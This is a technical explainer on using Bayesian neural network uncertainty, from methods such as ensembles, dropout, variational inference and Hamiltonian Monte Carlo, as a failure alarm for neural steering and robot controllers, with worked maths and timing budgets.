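# Bayesian neural network uncertainty as a trust signal in safety-critical control

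## Neural controllers, Bayesian networks and the two kinds of uncertainty

A neural controller is a neural network that turns sensor readings into actions for a machine, for example a camera frame into a steering angle. It returns an action for every input, even one unlike anything in its training data, and usually gives no indication of whether to trust that action. A Bayesian neural network is one proposed remedy. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, have a probability distribution instead of fixed values, so an engineer can sample many versions of the network from that distribution, run them on the same input and measure how far their outputs spread. A wide spread serves as an alarm that can trigger a brake or a handover to a simpler controller or a human.

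### A controller and its loop

The standard example is a steering network from the chip maker NVIDIA, first called DAVE-2 and later PilotNet. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues collected about 72 hours of human driving to train it (*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, 2016). The network is tiny by today's standards, with nine layers and about 250,000 weights. It takes an image from one front-facing camera and outputs a single number, the inverse of the turning radius, because the radius itself goes to infinity on a straight road. Training reduced the squared difference between that number and the human driver's steering at the same moment. Nobody labelled lane markings or road edges. On a typical drive in Monmouth County, New Jersey, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns from one road to another.

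Engineers call this design end-to-end, because one network covers the whole path from sensor to actuator. It has since reached production cars. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, treat Tesla's Full Self-Driving V12 of 2024 as the turning point, when a single network replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules. Large vision-language-action models now do the same job for robots, with a written instruction as an extra input. For example, *CogACT2* (2026) takes four images by default (the main camera now and one second ago, plus a camera on each wrist) and returns a sequence of action vectors. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, announced Google DeepMind's newest model of this type in November. According to *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (2026), these models often have no built-in way to estimate their own confidence, so greater size has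 not provided the missing trust signal.

Unlike an image classifier's outputs, a controller's outputs affect its later inputs. In *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019) model this closed loop in discrete steps. At step $k$ the world has a state $x_k$, which includes the positions and speeds of the car and everything near it. The controller receives only an observation $o_k$, a noisy image of that state, and computes an action $u_k = \pi(o_k)$. The action and chance events such as traffic and weather change the state to $x_{k+1}$, which produces the next image. Bojarski's team built the same loop into a simulator that replays recorded video. After each steering command, the simulator shifts and rotates the next frame to match the view from the car's new position, and it resets the car whenever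 the car strays more than a metre from the lane centre.

Small errors can compound in this loop. A slight steering error leads to an image from slightly off-centre, which human drivers seldom produced, so the network has less to go on and errs more. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) explains that most learning methods assume inputs arrive independently from one fixed distribution, and a controller's own actions break that assumption. A mistake can come at any step, and every later step may then involve unfamiliar inputs. In the worst case, as *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) explains, the total error of a network that merely copies demonstrations grows with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the length of a drive can quadruple the error. Bojarski and colleagues countered this by adding shifted and rotated images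 to the training set, each with a steering label that would bring the car back within two seconds. This helps with drift from the lane but does little for a kind of road that is missing from the training data.

### Why the confidence of a single network misleads

One of the NVIDIA test images shows a forest with no road. The activations in the first layers were mostly noise, which NVIDIA's researchers took to mean that the network extracted no useful information from the image. The last layer still converts any input it receives into a steering command.

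PilotNet in its original form gives no confidence figure at all, so a natural first step is to rebuild it as a classifier. Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, did this by cutting the range from −25 to +25 degrees into 200 bins of a quarter of a degree each. A classifier computes a raw score $f_c$ for every bin $c$ and passes the scores through the softmax function, which makes them positive and makes them sum to one:

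$$p_c = \frac{e^{f_c}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}$$

The largest $p_c$ is a very poor measure of the network's confidence far from the training data, mostly for geometric reasons.

Most such networks use the ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones alone. A network of ReLU layers divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, followed an input $x$ outward by multiplying it by an ever larger number $\alpha$. Past some point the path stays in one region for good, where the scores have the form

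$$f_c(\alpha x) = \alpha\, v_c \cdot x + a_c .$$

The gap between the highest score and the others then grows without limit. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the largest probability tends to 1. This holds for almost every direction, under a very mild condition on the weights. Temperature scaling, a common fix for overconfidence that divides all the scores by a constant, does not change this limit.

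A camera cannot deliver arbitrarily large pixel values, so the theorem does not apply directly to images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge, but their measurements show the problem there too. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and ran it on photographs of house numbers. Its average confidence was 0.80 on the house numbers, compared with 0.95 on new photographs of animals and vehicles. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of the animal and vehicle photographs also accepted 78% of the house numbers, which makes it close to useless as an alarm.

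### A distribution over the weights

The softmax output comes from one set of weights and does not show whether other sets would have fitted the training data equally well. In a network with hundreds of thousands of weights, a great many would. These sets steer in roughly the same way on highways, where the training data constrain them, but can steer differently on a dirt track, where no data do.

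The Bayesian treatment starts from a prior $p(w)$, a distribution over the weights $w$ before any data come in. A common choice is a normal distribution centred on zero. The training data $\mathcal{D}$ then shift probability towards weights that reproduce the demonstrations, and Bayes' rule gives the result, the posterior:

$$p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\, p(w)}{p(\mathcal{D})}$$

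A weight sample is one complete set of weights $w_t$ drawn from the posterior or from an approximation to it. Each sample is an ordinary network that can steer the car by itself. The predictive distribution gives the probability of an output $y$ for an input $x$ after averaging over all the weights, each counted according to its posterior probability:

$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\, dw \;\approx\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(y \mid x, w_t)$$

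In practice, a computer approximates the integral by averaging over $T$ samples. The exact posterior can be computed only for the simplest networks (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*), so practical systems draw their samples from approximations that take less computation. The 2018 driving study used $T = 128$.

Suppose a controller has two actions, left and right, and two weight samples. On a familiar bend, both samples give left a probability of 0.96, and so does their average. On a dirt track, one sample gives left 0.96 and the other gives right 0.96. Each sample is as overconfident as any single network, but their average gives each action a probability of 0.5.

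For a two-class ReLU network there is a proof that averaging of this kind limits the runaway confidence. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, put a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ on the last layer's weights alone. Let $\phi$ stand for the features that the earlier layers compute from the input. A single network's score is $\mu \cdot \phi$, and averaging over the weights replaces it, to a good approximation, with

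$$z = \frac{\mu \cdot \phi}{\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{\pi}{8}\, \phi^{\top} \Sigma\, \phi}} .$$

Far from the data, the numerator grows in proportion to the distance. The square root in the denominator does too, because the variance $\phi^{\top}\Sigma\phi$ grows with the distance squared. The ratio therefore approaches a constant, and the confidence levels off below 1. This analysis suits steering networks, since the 2019 driving study also kept its image-processing layers fixed and placed distributions only on the last few layers.

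The limit on confidence depends on the width of the weight distribution, and a narrow distribution can leave it uncomfortably close to 1. In a second paper, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) acknowledge that a Bayesian ReLU network can still underestimate its uncertainty far from the data. To correct this, they add a term whose variance grows with the cube of the distance from the data.

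### Entropy and the two kinds of uncertainty

Entropy measures how undecided a distribution is. For outcomes with probabilities $p_c$ it is

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c ,$$

in bits if the logarithm has base 2 and in nats if it is the natural logarithm. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the most that two outcomes allow. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has none.

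Suppose one coin is known to be fair, and another is drawn at random from a box containing equal numbers of two-headed and two-tailed coins. Before the first toss, the best forecast for either coin is fifty-fifty, with an entropy of 1 bit. A single toss of the second coin reveals how it will land every time, but even a thousand tosses of the fair coin don't make its next toss easier to predict.

The first coin illustrates aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the data and which more data of the same kind will not remove. The second illustrates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge and shrinks with the right data. In *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) links epistemic uncertainty to the density of training examples. This uncertainty is low where examples are plentiful and higher where they are sparse.

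Sun glare is a good driving example of aleatoric uncertainty. NVIDIA's recordings include drives with the sun low in the sky, when light reflected off the road and scattered in the windshield. If glare washes out a lane line, the image no longer contains the line's position, and human drivers facing near-identical images will have steered a little differently. More footage of glare helps the network estimate how wide that variation is, but cannot reduce it. With enough such footage, the weight samples should all give much the same broad distribution, just as everyone gives the same odds for the fair coin.

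To illustrate epistemic uncertainty, Michelmore and colleagues imagine a network trained only on highways that then receives an image of a dirt track. The network still outputs a steering angle, as it does for any image. Different samples of its weights may each predict a different angle with high confidence, and training on some footage of dirt tracks would make their predictions agree.

The dirt track is an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike those in the training data. The term is relative to a particular training set. PilotNet's recordings included unpaved roads, but its developers kept only the frames in which the driver was following a lane, so an ordinary turn at a junction was out of distribution for that network. Sometimes each part of an input is familiar and only the combination is new. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action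 Policies*, gave a simulated robot a familiar instruction in a familiar scene that did not contain the objects the instruction named. Detectors that used only the images or only the instruction did no better than chance, while scores based on the combined input detected the mismatch.

Epistemic uncertainty matters most for a trust signal because it should rise when the controller meets situations its training did not prepare it for. Aleatoric uncertainty can still cause a crash. If drivers in the training data passed an obstacle on the left as often as on the right, a controller that outputs the average angle will steer straight at it. The division between the two kinds also depends on the system's design. Gillis and Trappenberg call the division a modelling convention, and the glare-washed road might be much less ambiguous for a car with radar as well as a camera.

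### The assumption behind the alarm

Using this uncertainty as an alarm means assuming that disagreement among weight samples marks the inputs on which the controller may fail. The mathematics above doesn't guarantee this. The assumption holds only if unfamiliar inputs make the samples disagree and the controller performs badly on the inputs where they disagree.

Networks trained on the same demonstrations can behave differently where those demonstrations leave the behaviour loosely constrained, so Keller and colleagues reasonably treat disagreement between them as an indirect signal of how well the training data cover a situation. But the disagreement has to come from differences in the weights. Many robot models generate their actions partly at random, so repeated runs of one fixed model mainly show that randomness. In *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action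 Models*, Lee and Har (2026) made small random changes to the weights instead, and disagreement among the altered copies detected failures more reliably than repeated runs did.

The Keller group tested the second half on a small vision-language-action model in simulated household tasks. They altered the starting conditions in many ways, such as dimming the light, moving the camera or rewording the instruction. For each change, they compared how clearly an uncertainty score detected it with how much the robot's success rate fell. The rank correlation was between 0.75 and 0.79 for all three scores. One score measured disagreement between two separately trained policies, and the other two measured distance from the training data inside a single network.

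That is a strong relationship for one model in one simulator, but there are large exceptions, which the paper reports under the heading "Unfamiliarity is not harm". Among the changes that one of the distance scores detected almost perfectly, some lowered the robot's success rate by less than 20 percentage points and others made it fail every time. Mild image noise raised the reading of a detector on the wrist camera but didn't lower the success rate, so an alarm triggered by that noise would have stopped the robot unnecessarily.

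## Drawing weight samples within the time a controller has

A steering network with 250,000 weights has a posterior over a space of 250,000 dimensions. Bayes' rule gives the relative height of the posterior at any point, but finding where most of the probability lies takes a search. The probability collects in many regions, called modes, where the weights fit the training data well. Most routes between modes pass through weights that fit the data badly. Every practical method covers only part of this space, and the alarm can fail to sound because of what the method leaves out. The methods also differ in how many samples a controller can run before its next command is due.

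### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo comes closest to sampling the true posterior. It treats the negative logarithm of the posterior as a landscape, in which good weights lie in the valleys:

$$U(w) = -\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid w) - \log p(w)$$

The algorithm starts at a set of weights, gives it a random momentum $r$ and simulates a particle sliding across the landscape without friction. The simulation takes many short steps, and each needs the gradient of $U$ over the whole training set. At the end, the algorithm computes the total energy $E = U(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}|r|^2$ and accepts the new weights with probability $\min(1, e^{E_{\text{start}} - E_{\text{end}}})$, which corrects for numerical error. The constant $p(\mathcal{D})$, which is infeasible to compute for a large network, cancels out. Repeating the procedure produces a chain of complete weight sets, which the engineer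 stores. Drawing a sample at run time means running the network with one of them.

With unlimited time, the chain would sample the whole posterior. To see how much computation this takes in practice, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran the method on 512 of Google's machine-learning chips. For an image classifier with 20 layers, each sample took 70,248 gradient steps. Three chains yielded 720 usable samples and took as much computation as more than 60 million ordinary passes through the training data. Even then, the chains had not fully mixed. By a standard convergence measure, they gave similar predictions on about 91% of the test outputs, but some individual weights clearly followed different distributions in different chains.

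Izmailov's team used this method as a reference for ones that need less computation, and never proposed it for practical use. Several comparisons below rely on it. Their results also count against equating a faithful posterior with a safe one. On images degraded by noise, blur and similar corruptions, the Hamiltonian samples together classified 71% correctly, about the same as a single network, while an ensemble of 50 ordinary networks classified 77% correctly.

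Newer samplers are much faster. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (2025) starts each chain from an already trained network, so the chain doesn't spend time in regions of low probability. It also uses a fixed number of gradient evaluations, which makes the amount of computation predictable. The original algorithm still scaled poorly to large datasets, so *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (2026) develops a version that works on small batches of data. According to *Position* (Sommer and Rügamer, 2026), sampling now takes about as long as the initial training, while older methods took 10 or 100 times as long.

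That solves the training half of the problem, but prediction still requires one pass through the network per stored sample for each new input. Sommer and Rügamer say that prediction with modern samplers can take up to 1,000 times as much computation as prediction with a single network. They want researchers to work on distillation, which compresses a large set of samples into a small one that gives nearly the same predictions.

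### Mean-field variational inference

Variational inference replaces the search with an optimisation. The engineer chooses a simple family of distributions $q(w)$, and training finds the member of the family closest to the posterior. In the mean-field version, every weight has its own normal distribution, independent of all the others. Training adjusts the means and widths to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\right).$$

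The first term rewards weights that reproduce the demonstrations. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far $q$ departs from the prior and penalises that departure. Maximising the whole expression is equivalent to minimising the divergence from $q$ to the true posterior.

The network stores two numbers per weight, a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$, so it is twice the size of an ordinary one. To draw a sample, the computer generates a standard normal random number $\varepsilon_i$ for each weight and sets $w_i = \mu_i + \sigma_i \varepsilon_i$.

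The main weakness is that each weight is drawn independently. If raising one weight and lowering another leaves the steering angle unchanged, the posterior forms a long diagonal ridge that independent draws cannot follow. Training narrows both weights' distributions until the draws stay on the ridge, which makes the joint distribution much too narrow along the ridge's length. A single normal distribution per weight also fits only one mode of the posterior and misses the others.

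### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a way to prevent overfitting. During training, each pass sets a random fraction of the network's units to zero, so no unit can depend too heavily on another. Engineers normally switch dropout off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, so every pass uses a different random set of units and counts as a weight sample. The network stores one set of weights and a dropout rate.

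Amini, Soleimany and colleagues (2018) applied the method to steering in *Spatial Uncertainty Sampling for End to End Control*. They trained a nine-layer network on over seven hours of driving, and it ran in real time on the computer of a modified Toyota Prius. In the image-processing layers, they switched off whole feature maps (the image-shaped outputs of individual filters) because neighbouring values within a map are often so similar that dropping only a few removes little information.

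The samples all come from one trained network and stay close to it, so dropout also misses the other modes. Gillis and Trappenberg note that raising the dropout rate widens the spread but also weakens the network. In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) added dropout to NVIDIA's DAVE-2 steering network and used it to drive a car in a simulator. With dropout rates above 40%, the car could not complete a lap.

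### Deep ensembles

To build a deep ensemble, an engineer trains the whole network several times, commonly five. Each run starts from different random weights and uses the training data in a different order. The engineer stores each trained network as one weight sample.

Training runs with different starting points usually end in different modes, which gives ensembles a kind of diversity that dropout and mean-field inference lack. But each member is a single point, so an ensemble does not capture the spread within a mode. In a small example in *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020), the ensemble found several modes but gave no estimate of the uncertainty around each. *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles* (2022) combined the two kinds of spread by training ensembles whose members also used dropout or similar randomness. In several settings, these approximated the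 posterior more accurately than plain ensembles did.

Ensembles have performed best on general benchmarks, though their lead narrows once each member's confidence is calibrated. Training time, storage and computation grow in proportion to the number of members. *Flowing with Confidence* (2026) identifies memory as a limit on small onboard devices.

Sharing weights among ensemble members saves memory but tends to remove the disagreement that makes an ensemble useful. In BatchEnsemble, all members share one large weight matrix in each layer, and each member scales it with its own small set of multipliers. A 2026 analysis that Gillis and Trappenberg cite found that the members computed nearly identical functions and detected unfamiliar inputs poorly.

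### The Laplace approximation and the last layers

The Laplace approximation can add uncertainty to a network that someone has already trained. Near its highest point $w^*$, the logarithm of the posterior looks roughly like an upside-down bowl:

$$\log p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) \approx \log p(w^* \mid \mathcal{D}) - \tfrac{1}{2}(w - w^*)^{\top} H\, (w - w^*)$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $U$ at $w^*$. A bowl of this shape corresponds to a normal distribution with mean $w^*$ and covariance $H^{-1}$. The more sharply the bowl curves in a direction, the more tightly the data constrain that combination of weights. Each weight sample is a random draw from this distribution.

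Unlike mean-field inference, the full version captures correlations between weights, but it still covers only one mode and assumes that the posterior is bowl-shaped. The more immediate obstacle is the size of $H$, which has 62.5 billion entries for 250,000 weights. Practical versions therefore either approximate $H$ or apply the method only to the last layer. For a last layer with 100 weights, the matrix has only 10,000 entries.

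A last-layer method treats the features $\phi$ from the earlier layers as fixed and puts a distribution only on the last layer's weights, which was enough for the proof that averaging limits runaway confidence. If those weights have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the steering angle has mean $\mu \cdot \phi$ and variance $\phi^{\top}\Sigma\,\phi$, and one pass through the network gives both without sampling. An engineer who wants samples can compute the features once and multiply them by many random versions of the last layer, which takes very little time. Other last-layer methods learn the distribution during training, or attach several output layers to shared features to form a last-layer ensemble.

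Last-layer methods cannot recover information that the earlier layers have discarded, because a last-layer posterior "can only capture what its input features" retain (*Coherent Moment Propagation*, 2026). If a dirt track and a highway produce nearly the same features, every sample of the last layer will steer nearly the same way on both.

The two main remedies are LULA and spectral-normalized neural Gaussian processes (SNGPs). LULA adds features with output weights of zero, so they can change the variance without changing the predictions. SNGPs constrain the earlier layers during training so that inputs far from the training data also have features far from those of the training data. Gillis and Trappenberg rate SNGPs among the strongest single-network methods, close to a deep ensemble in quality with roughly the compute of one pass. SNGPs do not represent separate modes either.

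### Whether dropout and ensembles count as Bayesian

*Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) argues for dropout by relating it to a deep Gaussian process, a Bayesian model built from layers of random functions. The paper's appendix shows that minimising the usual dropout loss in effect minimises the divergence between an approximate distribution and that model's posterior. On this view, dropout is variational inference with an unusual family of distributions, in which random switches multiply fixed weights.

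*On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier work showing that the dropout loss is not strictly a valid variational objective. It also cites an argument based on repeated data. A posterior should narrow as evidence accumulates, but in a linear model the spread from dropout stays the same however much data arrives, provided the dropout rate and the penalty on large weights stay fixed. The original theory partly addresses this by requiring the penalty to weaken as the dataset grows, but engineers who leave the default settings in place lose that protection.

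By contrast, ensembles' inventors presented them in 2017 as an alternative to Bayesian methods, and others later argued that they are Bayesian. The predictive distribution is an average over weights that fit the data, and a few points from different modes may approximate that average better than many points from a single mode. Izmailov's team found some support for this. Their ensemble of 50 networks chose the same class as the Hamiltonian reference on 91.5% of test images, compared with 88.8% for mean-field inference. One Hamiltonian chain agreed with the other two on 94.0%.

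However, ordinary training does not ensure that the number of ensemble members in a mode is proportional to that mode's posterior probability. Sommer and Rügamer accept ensembles as a strong baseline but consider them a valid approximation to the posterior only in special cases. In one such case, training pulls each member towards its own random draw from the prior, which makes the finished ensemble behave more like a set of posterior samples.

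Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, explain the success of ensembles without relying on a posterior. They retrained classifiers on randomly reweighted copies of the training data, using several random seeds for each copy. This let them separate the disagreement caused by the data from that caused by the training procedure. An ensemble trained on one dataset captures only the disagreement from the training procedure, but this was the larger part. For a driving network, such an ensemble misses how much the steering would change if the training data had come from other journeys.

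An alarm tuned on test drives works if the spread of the predictions rises where the alarm should sound. There is good reason to think ensembles provide this, whether or not they count as Bayesian. Whether they do matters more when someone wants to read the share of samples that steer safely as the probability that the controller is safe. For an ensemble of five, that share can only move in steps of 20 percentage points, and the theory behind interpreting it as a probability is contested.

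### Low uncertainty in the gaps between data

Suppose a drone's controller was trained on slow and fast flight but nothing in between. Its uncertainty should rise at medium speed. Foong and colleagues proved that for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, dropout cannot produce this rise and, in some simple cases, mean-field inference can produce very little of it.

The argument for dropout is short. With the first layer fixed, such a network computes $f(x) = \sum_i w_i\, h_i(x) + b$, where $h_i(x)$ is the output of hidden unit $i$. Dropout switches the units on and off independently, so their variances add up:

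$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)] = \sum_i \mathrm{Var}[w_i]\, h_i(x)^2 + \mathrm{Var}[b]$$

Each $h_i(x)$ is zero on one side of a boundary and rises in a straight line on the other. Its square therefore curves upwards, and so does the sum of these squares. Between any two points, a function that curves upwards is never higher than it is at the higher of the two. If the standard deviation is 1 degree at both a slow speed and a fast one, it is at most 1 degree at every speed between them.

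For mean-field inference, the result is weaker and applies only to certain lines through the input space. On those lines, the variance at an intermediate point can't exceed the sum of the variances at the ends, so the standard deviation in this example is at most 1.4 degrees. Correlations between weights could allow a larger variance, but mean-field inference treats the weights as independent.

Foong's group trained small networks on two separate clusters of points to check that the approximation was causing the overconfidence. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave clearly higher uncertainty in the gap between the clusters than near the data. Mean-field inference and dropout gave uncertainty as low in the gap as at the clusters.

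Deeper networks remove the mathematical obstacle, because with two hidden layers both families can represent essentially any pattern of means and variances. But training often failed to find a good pattern, and both methods were frequently overconfident in the gap by a factor of about ten. One experiment started from weights that already had high uncertainty there, and further training removed that uncertainty. This suggests that the training objective is at least part of the cause.

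The defect led to poor data selection in a test on measurements from a ship's propulsion system. An algorithm repeatedly requested the data point about which the network was least certain, then retrained the network. With exact inference for an infinitely wide network, this cut the prediction error to 0.04, compared with 0.12 for points chosen at random. With mean-field inference in a network with one hidden layer, the error was 0.94, compared with 0.15 for random choice. The algorithm had skipped whole clusters of data that lay between others. With dropout, the error was 0.69, compared with 0.22 for random choice.

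Later work has not settled the doubts about the two methods. Farquhar and colleagues argued in 2020 that assuming independence between weights matters less as networks get deeper, but their evidence was mainly benchmark scores and comparisons of weight distributions. A year later, Izmailov's team compared approximate Bayesian methods on a deep image classifier and found that the predictions from mean-field inference matched the Hamiltonian reference least closely. *ELBOing Stein* (Rønning, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2024) shows that the problem extends to a method that moves a set of weight samples towards the posterior while pushing them apart. The method's uncertainty collapses even in small Bayesian networks unless the number of samples grows with the network. The paper's remedy, replacing each sample with a small distribution, prevented the collapse in networks of small to moderate size.

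Foong's group considers the defect most relevant to problems with few inputs, such as speeds or joint angles, where a new situation often lies between familiar ones. For a drone or a robot arm with a dozen sensor readings, there is good reason to avoid both methods, or at least to test them on a gap deliberately left in the data. It is less clear how much the defect matters for a camera-based controller, because "between" has no such simple meaning in the space of all possible images.

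### How many samples fit in a control period

A controller that sends 50 commands per second has 20 milliseconds for each. The camera, the steering command and the actuator use part of that time, which might leave 10 milliseconds for the alarm.

Grewal and colleagues measured what their steering network needs on a desktop processor with eight cores, without using the graphics card. An ensemble of 5 took 2.5 ms per image and an ensemble of 50 took 17.7 ms. With dropout, 32 passes took 13.6 ms and 128 passes took 46.9 ms. A straight line through each pair of figures gives a rough cost model:

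$$t_{\text{ensemble}} \approx 0.8 + 0.34\,T \text{ ms}, \qquad t_{\text{dropout}} \approx 2.5 + 0.35\,T \text{ ms}$$

Each extra sample therefore takes about a third of a millisecond with either method. The controller has time for 27 ensemble members or 21 dropout passes in 10 ms, and for 56 members or 50 passes in the full 20 ms. Running 128 passes, the number in the 2018 driving study, would take almost all of a 50 ms period and so limit the car to 20 commands per second. Running the 1,000 stored samples of a long Markov chain would take about a third of a second, during which a car at 30 miles per hour travels 4.5 metres.

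Ensembles need less computation mainly because they can work with fewer samples. In the same study, five ensemble members predicted failures better than 128 dropout passes. But fewer samples make the uncertainty estimate noisier. If the outputs are roughly normal, the relative error of a variance estimated from $T$ samples is about $\sqrt{2/(T-1)}$, which is 71% for 5 samples, 25% for 32 and 13% for 128. Small samples also bias estimates of mutual information.

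Memory was not a serious constraint at this scale. Each network took up about 4.7 megabytes, and the whole program used 1.37 gigabytes with 50 members, compared with 635 megabytes for dropout.

These timings may be optimistic because they are averages, while a controller has to meet its deadline on every frame. The test also ran with exclusive use of all 16 processor threads, which would rarely be possible on a car's computer. But the alarm can run less often than the steering. One network can steer at 50 commands per second while the sampled networks check every fifth frame, which delays the warning by at most a tenth of a second plus the computing time.

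### Embedded processors and large policies

Small onboard processors have much less computing power than a desktop machine, so the most useful savings come from avoiding repeated passes. Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, did this with a method called the probabilistic forward pass. It treats every weight and every intermediate value as normally distributed and carries means and variances through the network together. Suppose a weight has mean $m_i$ and variance $s_i^2$, and its input has mean $h_i$ and variance $v_i$. If all of these are independent, a unit that adds up the products has

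$$\text{mean} = \sum_i m_i h_i, \qquad \text{variance} = \sum_i \left( s_i^2 h_i^2 + m_i^2 v_i + s_i^2 v_i \right).$$

After each nonlinear step, the method approximates the true result with a normal distribution that has the same mean and variance, so it needs only a single pass instead of many samples. On embedded ARM processors, it was several orders of magnitude faster than a straightforward implementation of variational sampling. Because it approximates the output of a variational network, it also misses whatever that network's weight distribution misses.

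Klein also tested last-layer ensembles with an extra training term that pushes the output layers towards different predictions. These were the fastest of the methods compared. Output layers that share features tend to end up agreeing with each other. The extra term counters this, but it cannot restore details that the features have lost.

Vision-language-action models pose the same problem at a much larger scale. Keller and colleagues point out that every extra ensemble member must be pre-trained separately, fine-tuned again whenever the main model adapts to a new task, and run for every uncertainty score. They instead attached small uncertainty modules to the internal features of a single trained model. Lee and Har also consider exact inference infeasible for such models. Their method changes the weights at random, which requires no retraining but samples only weights close to one solution.

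Sampling only part of the model can also save time. In many of these models, a large network encodes the images and the instruction once, and a smaller one turns random noise into a sequence of actions over several steps. If encoding took 80 ms and generating actions took 5 ms, sampling the whole model ten times would take 850 ms, while encoding once and sampling the smaller network ten times would take 130 ms. *Coherent Moment Propagation* goes further and puts a normal distribution on the last layer of a pre-trained action generator. It builds on BayesDiff, a 2024 method that carries a mean and a variance through every generation step, so the final variance measures the uncertainty of the output.

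A team that fine-tunes its own model can also sample only the weights it is adjusting. Sommer and Rügamer recommend this for large models and cite an experiment that sampled 218 million of the 8 billion weights in the language model Llama 3. The chance of ranking an unfamiliar input as more suspicious than a familiar one rose from 80% with ordinary fine-tuning to 95%, although the model became slightly worse at predicting English text. The experiment did not involve a robot, and the measured uncertainty does not include uncertainty about the frozen weights.

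For a network the size of PilotNet, an ensemble of five to ten networks is the sensible default. It runs comfortably within a control period, and its members come from different modes of the posterior. The other methods make sense when limits on memory, processing power or training compute rule out an ensemble.

| Method | What the engineer stores | How to draw one sample | What it misses | Where it fits |
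|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Hundreds of full weight sets | Run one stored set | Regions the chain has not reached | Offline reference for small networks |
| Chains started from trained networks | Up to thousands of full weight sets | Run one stored set | Modes far from every starting point | Small networks, after distillation to a few dozen samples |
| Mean-field variational inference | A mean and a width for every weight | Draw each weight independently | Correlations, other modes, gaps in the data | Embedded processors, with a single analytic pass |
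| Monte Carlo dropout | One weight set and a dropout rate | Switch off random units | Other modes, gaps in the data | Networks that already use dropout, where memory is short |
| Deep ensemble | Usually 5 to 10 full weight sets | Run one member | Spread within each mode | Small controllers |
| Last-layer Laplace | One weight set and a small covariance matrix | Draw the last layer, or compute the variance directly | Uncertainty in the features, other modes | Trained networks that nobody can retrain |
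| Last-layer ensemble | Shared features and several output layers | Run one output layer | Uncertainty in the features | Very short control periods |
| Random changes to the weights | One weight set | Add small random changes | Other modes | Large policies, when retraining costs too much |
| Sampling only the fine-tuned weights | One frozen model and many small weight sets | Load one small set | Uncertainty in the frozen weights | Large models that a team fine-tunes itself |

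## Computing entropy and mutual information for discrete actions

A controller with discrete actions chooses from a fixed list of bins. Michelmore and colleagues used 200 steering bins and 128 dropout passes, so each camera frame produced a table with 128 rows and 200 columns. Each row holds one weight sample's probabilities for all the bins, which sum to one. Four measures each reduce such a table to a single number, and computing them takes almost no time compared with the dropout passes.

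Many vision-language-action models represent each continuous action as discrete tokens. *AWARE* (2026) uses 256 bins per action value, and for one model it computes the entropy of 56 action values at once. A robot arm needs several values at every moment, so *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) keeps a separate entropy for each degree of freedom.

### The four measures

Let $p_{tc}$ be the probability of action $c$ under weight sample $t$. Averaging $p_{tc}$ over the $T$ samples gives the predictive distribution $\bar p_c$.

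The variation ratio is the share of samples that depart from the most popular action. In the 2018 driving study, every pass votes for its most probable bin $c_t$, and

$$V = 1 - \frac{1}{T}\,\max_c\,\bigl(\text{number of passes with } c_t = c\bigr).$$

If the same bin is most probable in 96 of the 128 passes, $V$ is 0.25. An older version draws one action at random from each pass's probabilities and counts those draws. With many passes, its value approaches $1 - \max_c \bar p_c$. The two versions can give very different values because the first counts only each pass's most probable bin and ignores how probable that bin was.

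Predictive entropy is the entropy of the averaged probabilities, and it measures total uncertainty:

$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_c \bar p_c \log \bar p_c$$

Expected entropy reverses the order of the two steps. It takes the entropy of each sample's prediction and then averages:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} H(p_t) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\sum_c p_{tc}\log p_{tc}$$

Mutual information is the difference between them:

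$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(p_t)$$

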